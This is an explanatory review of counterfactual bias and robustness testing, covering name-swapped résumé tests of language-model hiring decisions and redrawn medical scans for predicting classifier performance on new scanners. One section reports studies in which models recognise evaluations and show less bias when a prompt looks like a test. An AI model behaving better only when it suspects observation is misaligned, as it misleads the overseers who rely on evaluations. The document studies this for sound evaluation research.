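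This doesn't show that newer models would also pass with fuller prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran gave minimal instructions, asking only for a decision on "an application under review". The models Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked nearly fair on a simple prompt. The low interview rate in the newer study (56%) doesn't guarantee many borderline cases either, because there were only 12 hiring profiles. If about seven were clear acceptances and the rest clear rejections, no name could have changed a decision.

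### What else a name conveys

Keita and colleagues point out that names can also suggest education, income and citizenship. Some names sound more foreign than others. First names go in and out of fashion and vary by region, so they may suggest an applicant's age or origin. If a model prefers one name to another, the paired test can't show which of these associations caused the preference.

The preference is still a failure, because nothing a name suggests about an applicant should affect the decision. But it shows only that the model responds to names, and attributing the effect to race requires more evidence. If the model was responding to social class, for example, the result might not apply to a wealthy Black applicant whose name is equally common among White people. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that human employers inferred social class from the names, but this doesn't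 show whether language models do.

Using many names for each group helps to rule out the possibility that a result comes from the quirks of a single name. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names, five for each combination of race and sex, and leaving out any one of them barely changed the results. But using many names would not separate the effect of race from that of income if most of the Black names suggested a lower income than the White ones. A tester would also need to match the names on income, or indicate race in a different way.

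Karvonen and Marks also left the names out and used membership of a university alumni network as the cue to race. The networks were for two historically Black colleges (Howard and Morehouse) and two mostly White universities (Georgetown and Emory). The four open-weight models still favoured the applicants from the Black colleges, by 2.3 to 7.6 points, so removing names doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a similar finding, that nine models could infer demographic identity from résumés without names.

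Colleges differ in prestige as well as race, so Karvonen and Marks looked inside the models for evidence of which mattered. A model represents its input as long lists of numbers. They averaged these over texts about Black and White people and found the direction *u* in which the averages differed most consistently. They then changed each list *v* to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where *u* has length 1 and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. This moves every applicant to the same neutral position along that direction. (They did the same for sex.) The correction brought the college gaps down to about two points or less, although the researchers had calculated it from separate texts that didn't compare these colleges. They take this as their best evidence that the models were responding to race. Names signalled race in those texts, however, so the direction might also include some of what names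 convey about class.

An edit that changes several things at once is even harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary for each. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by about 1 to 3%. But besides the name, title and pronouns, the researchers had changed the descriptions, so a woman might be called an "understanding" professional and a man a "technical" one.

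A check on 300 résumés used the same description for both versions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the total gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

The male advantage in salary is compatible with the female advantage in interviews because the two results come from different tasks. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites an earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues that found both patterns in the same two models. The models favored female names when choosing among candidates, but gave women lower salaries when judging candidates one at a time.

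Even a clean edit can give a false result if the groups end up with different applications. This happened to Vohra and Ravikiran when they reworded their instructions and reran part of the hiring test. The applications with Black names happened to be weaker. Under the original instructions, their ratings averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. One rewording appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but when they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

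### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model might recognise a test and behave more fairly than it would in use. Paired tests seem especially easy to recognise when the tester shows both versions together. Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among several people requesting aid. When the requests were identical except for names suggesting different races, the typical model always gave everyone the same amount. When the requests described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time. The average gap between White and other applicants rose from $36 to $121, even though Lukk had rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often with each situation.

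Some of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the absolute size of each model's gap, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. These differences can arise only once a model starts giving people different amounts.

The equal shares may not be a response to a test, either. Lukk notes that treating identical requests equally is simply correct. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this with a ranking task that allowed ties. The models tied every set of applications that differed only in the applicants' names, but they did the same when only a detail such as a hobby differed, which didn't require recognising a test of racial bias. The check isn't conclusive, because the models usually described the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness too.

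To measure recognition, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each had been for. These are the shares that a model described as a test of fairness or bias:

| What the request contained | In the model's own words | From a list of purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Identical applications with different names, side by side | 89% | 100% |
| Applications of varying quality with different names, side by side | 2% | 70% |
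| Applications of varying quality, with no difference in race or sex between the names | 5% | 74% |
| A single application | 0% | 10–96%, depending on the model |

The models apparently got the idea of a fairness test from the list of purposes, since they chose that option at least as often when the names didn't differ in race or sex. Their own descriptions are better evidence, and suggest that they recognise a test when they see two applications side by side but rarely when they see only one. A model might still suspect a test without saying so.

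More generally, models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 records of conversations and other tasks, some from evaluations and some from real users. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the ranking measure that Madras and Zemel used for cows, where guessing gives 0.5. They may have relied partly on a shortcut, because they rated records of real use as less test-like when a Claude model had written the responses.

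This result is only indirect evidence about paired tests. Eleven of the records came from a discrimination test, but Li and colleagues didn't report how often the models recognised those eleven. They also measured what models can do when asked, which may differ from what models detect while screening an application.

Recognizing a test matters only if it changes the model's decisions. Two experiments, neither involving hiring, suggest that it can. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' own values biased their answers much less when a note was added saying the prompt was part of an evaluation. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that six open models chose "they" more often and "he" less often when a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias. However, some of their prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word", which changes the question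 as well as making the test more obvious.

Karvonen and Marks showed the models one application at a time, so the models couldn't have identified the test by comparing paired versions. The company details might still have made the fuller prompt look more like real use, which would help explain the larger gaps. But the researchers didn't ask the models whether the prompts looked like a test. All their prompts also warned against discrimination, which could have made them look like one. Vohra and Ravikiran's figure of 0% for single applications, however, comes from prompts without that warning.

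## Medical scans redrawn as if from another scanner

A hospital that buys a new X-ray machine needs to know whether its diagnostic model will still work on the new images. D'Amour and colleagues' results on retinal photographs suggest that models that agree on images from familiar cameras may behave differently on those from a new one. Testing the model requires labelled images from the new machine, which can be hard to collect for an uncommon disease. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) redrew existing images as if another scanner had taken them, then compared how classifiers performed on the redrawn images and on real ones from that scanner.

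### Three steps to a redrawn image

The generator is of a type described by De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*. An encoder turns an image into lists of numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers, together with recorded facts such as the scanner and the patient's sex, back into an image. For each pixel the decoder gives an expected brightness μ and a spread σ. Redrawing takes three steps:

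1. Infer what is particular to this image. The encoder works out the numbers *z* that describe it, and the program stores whatever the decoder gets wrong at each pixel as ε = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the real brightness.
2. Change one recorded fact, for example the scanner's manufacturer from Philips to IDC.
3. Run the decoder again with the same *z* and the new fact. This gives a new expected brightness μ′ and spread σ′, and the redrawn pixel is x′ = μ′ + σ′ε.

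Suppose the decoder predicts a mean brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 5, and the real pixel is 110. Then ε is (110 − 100) / 5 = 2. If the decoder predicts a mean of 80 with the same standard deviation for an IDC scanner, the redrawn pixel is 80 + 2 × 5 = 90.

The result should show the same patient's ribs and heart with the other scanner's look. That depends on the generator storing information about the patient, and none about the scanner, in *z*. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that in one version of their model several values of *z* can fit an image equally well, so even unlimited data wouldn't guarantee finding the right one. The same problem arose in the epidemic forecaster, with two numbers that the early case counts couldn't separate.

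*Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), which used this kind of generator to imitate scanners, describes a simpler failure: the generator may not make the requested change. Extra training can fix this, but it may also make the generator exaggerate other attributes.

### Matching real patients to redrawn ones

Stammel and colleagues tested pneumonia detection on chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset and breast density grading on mammograms from the EMBED dataset. They trained three kinds of network (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer) with three random seeds each. In the main X-ray experiments, they trained each classifier on images from one manufacturer, or from patients of one recorded sex, and tested it on images from the other. They trained all the mammogram classifiers on images from one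 scanner model and tested them on images from three others.

For X-rays, the score was average precision, which is high when the images a model ranks as most likely to show pneumonia do show it. A model that ranks images at random gets a score about equal to the share of images with pneumonia. In the test data, this share was 6.1% for one manufacturer and 2.0% for the other, so directly comparing their scores would have confused the effect of the scanner with the effect of different pneumonia rates.

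The researchers therefore chose real comparison images with the same mix of pneumonia and age groups as the original test set, and gave the redrawn set the same size and share of pneumonia. To match the group with more pneumonia, they could use only 2,542 of the other manufacturer's 10,837 images. They matched the mammograms on breast density only. Because of this matching, even a perfect prediction would give the effect on a matched group, and a hospital's own patients may be a different mix.

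The baseline tests used the original test images with simple changes to brightness, contrast, sharpness, blur and gamma, which brightens or darkens the midtones. The table shows how well each kind of test predicted the real change in score.

| What changed | Correlation, redrawn images | Correlation, best simple change | Redrawn images got the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
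| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Both together | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammogram scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

On X-rays, classifiers performed worse when moved to real Philips images and better when moved to real IDC images. Tests on the redrawn images predicted both the drop and the improvement. Tests on images with simple changes underestimated the drop and did not predict the improvement.

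The simple changes were unlikely to do well in this comparison, because a blur is the same whichever scanner the hospital is buying. It can't predict that switching to one scanner will hurt performance and switching to the other will help. The classifiers had also seen blurred and recoloured images in training, which probably made those changes affect them less. A fairer baseline would use the same information about the target scanner as the generator, for example by shifting each image's brightness and contrast to that scanner's average. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that their baselines aren't exhaustive.

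Simple image changes are a better guide to real-world performance in some other settings. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared artificially damaged street scenes with real ones taken in bad weather, using models that label each part of a scene. The models' average performance on the two was strongly correlated, unlike the results for damaged and new photographs in the comparison of 204 classifiers.

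### What a correlation of 0.93 leaves open

Stammel and colleagues report the average error as well as the correlation, because predictions can correlate perfectly with the real losses and still be wrong. For example, if a test predicted losses of 1, 2 and 3 points and the real losses were 3, 6 and 9, the correlation would be 1, but each prediction would be a third of the real loss. The average error is shown here in points on a 100-point scale.

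| Test images from | Redrawn images | Best simple change |
|---|---|---|
| Philips (X-ray) | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| IDC (X-ray) | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Male patients (X-ray) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Female patients (X-ray) | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Senograph 2000D (mammogram) | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Lorad Selenia (mammogram) | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Clearview CSm (mammogram) | 0.3 | 1.3 |

For IDC, blurring gave as close an estimate as redrawing, even though it didn't predict the improvement. The 2000D mammograms are the clearest case of poor calibration. Estimates from the simple changes showed almost no loss and were off by 3.3 to 4.0 points. Estimates from the redrawn images were off by 3.1 points, so they probably missed most of the loss too, although they usually got its direction right.

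The correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems for choosing between classifiers. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in the opposite order. It was only 0.49 for the X-ray scanners, which means that about 114 of the 153 pairs formed by the 18 classifiers were in the right order. In 81 of the 153 pairs, one classifier was moving to Philips and the other to IDC. If every classifier did worse on Philips and better on IDC, as they did on average, the redrawn images ordered all 81 correctly. They then ordered only 33 of the other 72 correctly, or 46%, which is no better than chance.

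The test seems to have predicted which move would be harder, but not which classifiers it would affect most. For recorded sex, where τ was 0.70, the same arithmetic gives at least 49 correct out of 72 (68%). That is a better result for choosing between models, even though the correlation was lower.

The 18 observations aren't independent either, since they share test images, network types and a single generator. The evidence on whether the method would work for another scanner consists of two comparisons for X-rays and three for mammograms. Stammel and colleagues give no p-values for this reason. They also trained only one generator per collection, so we don't know how much the results would vary with the random seed.

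### What the generator has to know already

The generator's training data included images from every scanner in the experiments, even the one it would later imitate, but no diagnoses and no images of the test patients. The method therefore saves a hospital the work of labelling images from a new scanner, but it can't imitate a scanner without some images from it.

Adapting an existing generator may reduce the number of images needed. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, adapted a generator trained on one X-ray collection to another. They used it to change the view, the direction in which the X-rays pass through the chest. A generator adapted with 5% of the new collection succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 68.4% for one trained from scratch on the same images.

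The researchers must also supply a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. An arrow from disease to view, for instance, would mean that very sick patients are more often X-rayed lying down. Changing the disease could then change the view, but not vice versa. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) compares this approach with changing one fact and holding the others fixed. In Stammel and colleagues' diagram, scanner and sex each affect the image but not each other, so the two approaches are equivalent.

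The diagram does not include disease. Pneumonia was three times as common in one manufacturer's test images, so a generator trained without diagnoses could learn some signs of pneumonia as part of that scanner's look. Redrawing a scan might then add or remove signs of disease. Stammel and colleagues caution that changing a patient's recorded sex may similarly change other features correlated with sex in the data, including how the image was taken.

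Nobody can check a redrawn scan against a real one from the other machine, because the patient was never scanned on both at the same moment. Xing and colleagues instead used a separate classifier to test whether redrawn X-rays still matched the record on pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). With the type of generator that Stammel and colleagues used, the match was 66.5% after a change of sex and 70.6% after a change of view. It was 95.8% after a change of age, where the generator seems to have altered the images very little, so the classifier's own mistakes probably explain only a small part of the mismatch after the other changes. With newer generators, the match after a change of sex was 81% to 89%.

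This experiment didn't include scanner changes, and its generators had information about effusion, so the figures show that the risk is real but don't transfer directly. Stammel and colleagues' results agree with real scores, which is some evidence against severe damage to the signs of disease, but errors in opposite directions could cancel out. They leave review by radiologists to future work. Radiologists did review the edited X-rays in *RoentMod* (2025), another tool for finding shortcuts. Radiologists might well notice a vanished pneumonia but miss a faulty imitation of a scanner, since networks can detect scanner differences that people can't see, as happened with the breast scans.

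Redrawn images can reveal a shortcut even when they are imperfect. Xing and colleagues trained ten classifiers on data with increasingly strong links between view and effusion, then redrew test images with the other view. Even with no planted link, 11% of effusion predictions changed, and the share rose to 47% with the strongest link. The classifiers' ranking scores on real images gave little sign of a problem.

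### Erasing the disease and leaving the drain

When the cue is an object in one part of the picture, a tester can edit that part alone. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that adds noise to an X-ray, then removes it in small steps while following a written description. The tester marks one region to edit, for example to remove a disease, and another to keep unchanged. The generator follows the text closely in the first region and restores the second after every step. The rest of the picture may change slightly to avoid a visible seam.

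The second region is needed because generators also learn spurious correlations, such as that between collapsed lungs and chest drains. When the researchers used an earlier editing method to remove the signs of a collapsed lung from an X-ray, it removed the drain too. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports a similar fault, in which changing a finding on a chest X-ray also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex.

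Pérez-García and colleagues tested two shortcuts. In the first, every COVID-19 image came from one collection and every other image from another, so a classifier could learn to recognise the collection. They erased the disease from COVID-19 images but kept the collection's other features. To test the second, they erased collapsed lungs but kept the chest drains used to treat them. For each shortcut, they also tested a second classifier trained on data where the shortcut was less useful.

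| Classifier | Ordinary test | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, biased training data | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, better training data | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Collapsed lung, biased training data | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Collapsed lung, better training data | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier is a useful control because it should also have failed if the edits had left visible signs of disease or added marks that look like it. But every edited image in these two tests is free of the relevant disease, so a classifier that never diagnosed the disease would score 100%. Fixed marks also can't help with a scanner change, which affects the whole image.

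The researchers warn that a drop in performance on edited images may not carry over to real ones, because the edits may be poor. The real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, compared with more than 600 edited ones. Sixteen images are too few for a precise estimate, but they would be enough to distinguish a classifier that gets 18% of such images right from one that gets 90%, so even a handful of real cases is worth testing.

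### Generated test sets against real ones

Many checks on generated images test only whether they look real. In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025), a network trained to tell generated chest X-rays from real ones did hardly better than guessing, scoring 0.51 to 0.52 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. Those images were redrawn with the patient's race unchanged, which is the easiest case. In *Beyond Fidelity* (2026), Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration note that an image can score well on realism and still show impossible anatomy. Their toolkit reports several measures separately, including how often images break stated anatomical rules, and leaves the final judgment to experts.

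Comparing scores on generated and real test sets is more direct. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) did this to find the age and sex groups on which a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest CT scans performs worst. The reference was a real test set of 71,037 images, which was compared with a generated set of the same size and a small real set of 16,761 images, the kind a hospital might have.

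The generated set gave exactly the same ranking as the reference for the seven groups that could be compared, while the small real set had a rank correlation of 0.61. In groups with fewer than 1,500 images in the small real set, the generated set's average error was less than half as large (0.081 against 0.183, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect classifier). In larger groups, the small real set was more accurate, with an average error of 0.070 against 0.178.

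However, the generator had trained on 62,829 of the 87,798 images from which the researchers later drew both real test sets. Its training data therefore included many of the reference patients, which may explain part of the agreement. A hospital with only a small test set would have no such collection to train on. The researchers also leave open whether generated images can be used to rank different classifiers, which a hospital would need to do when choosing between products.

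Outside medicine, *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with drone images and got opposite answers in two cases. In the first, four systems looked for road debris in 76 real and 200 generated images. All four scored lower on the generated images, and one system's false alarms rose from 1.9 to 10.2 per image. The systems ranked in the same order on both sets, with a clear leader, but the other three scored too close together to rank with confidence.

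In the second case, four detectors looked for people and vehicles. These are their average-precision scores out of 100:

| Detector | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.45 | 26.37 |
| RF-DETR | 19.13 | 39.12 |
| YOLO11m | 18.99 | 31.37 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.25 | 31.23 |

The best detector on real images came last on the generated ones. The scores on real images are close together, and Zhi and colleagues give no margins of error for them, so that ranking is uncertain. But a developer who relied on the generated images would have thought RF-DETR was far ahead, when it was about level with the others on real images.

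The reversal may not be due to the image generator, because the generated images showed different subjects, such as fires, water rescues and street vendors, while the real ones came from a general collection of drone pictures. The generated images also contained too few small objects. In three of the five kinds of scene, about 1% or less of the generated objects were as small as the smallest quarter of objects in real pictures of such scenes. Zhi and colleagues don't claim that this caused the reversal. They had 194 real pictures of the same five kinds of scene. Running the detectors on those would have helped to separate the effect of the subjects from that of the generator, though 194 pictures may be too few to rank detectors whose real scores differ by about two points.
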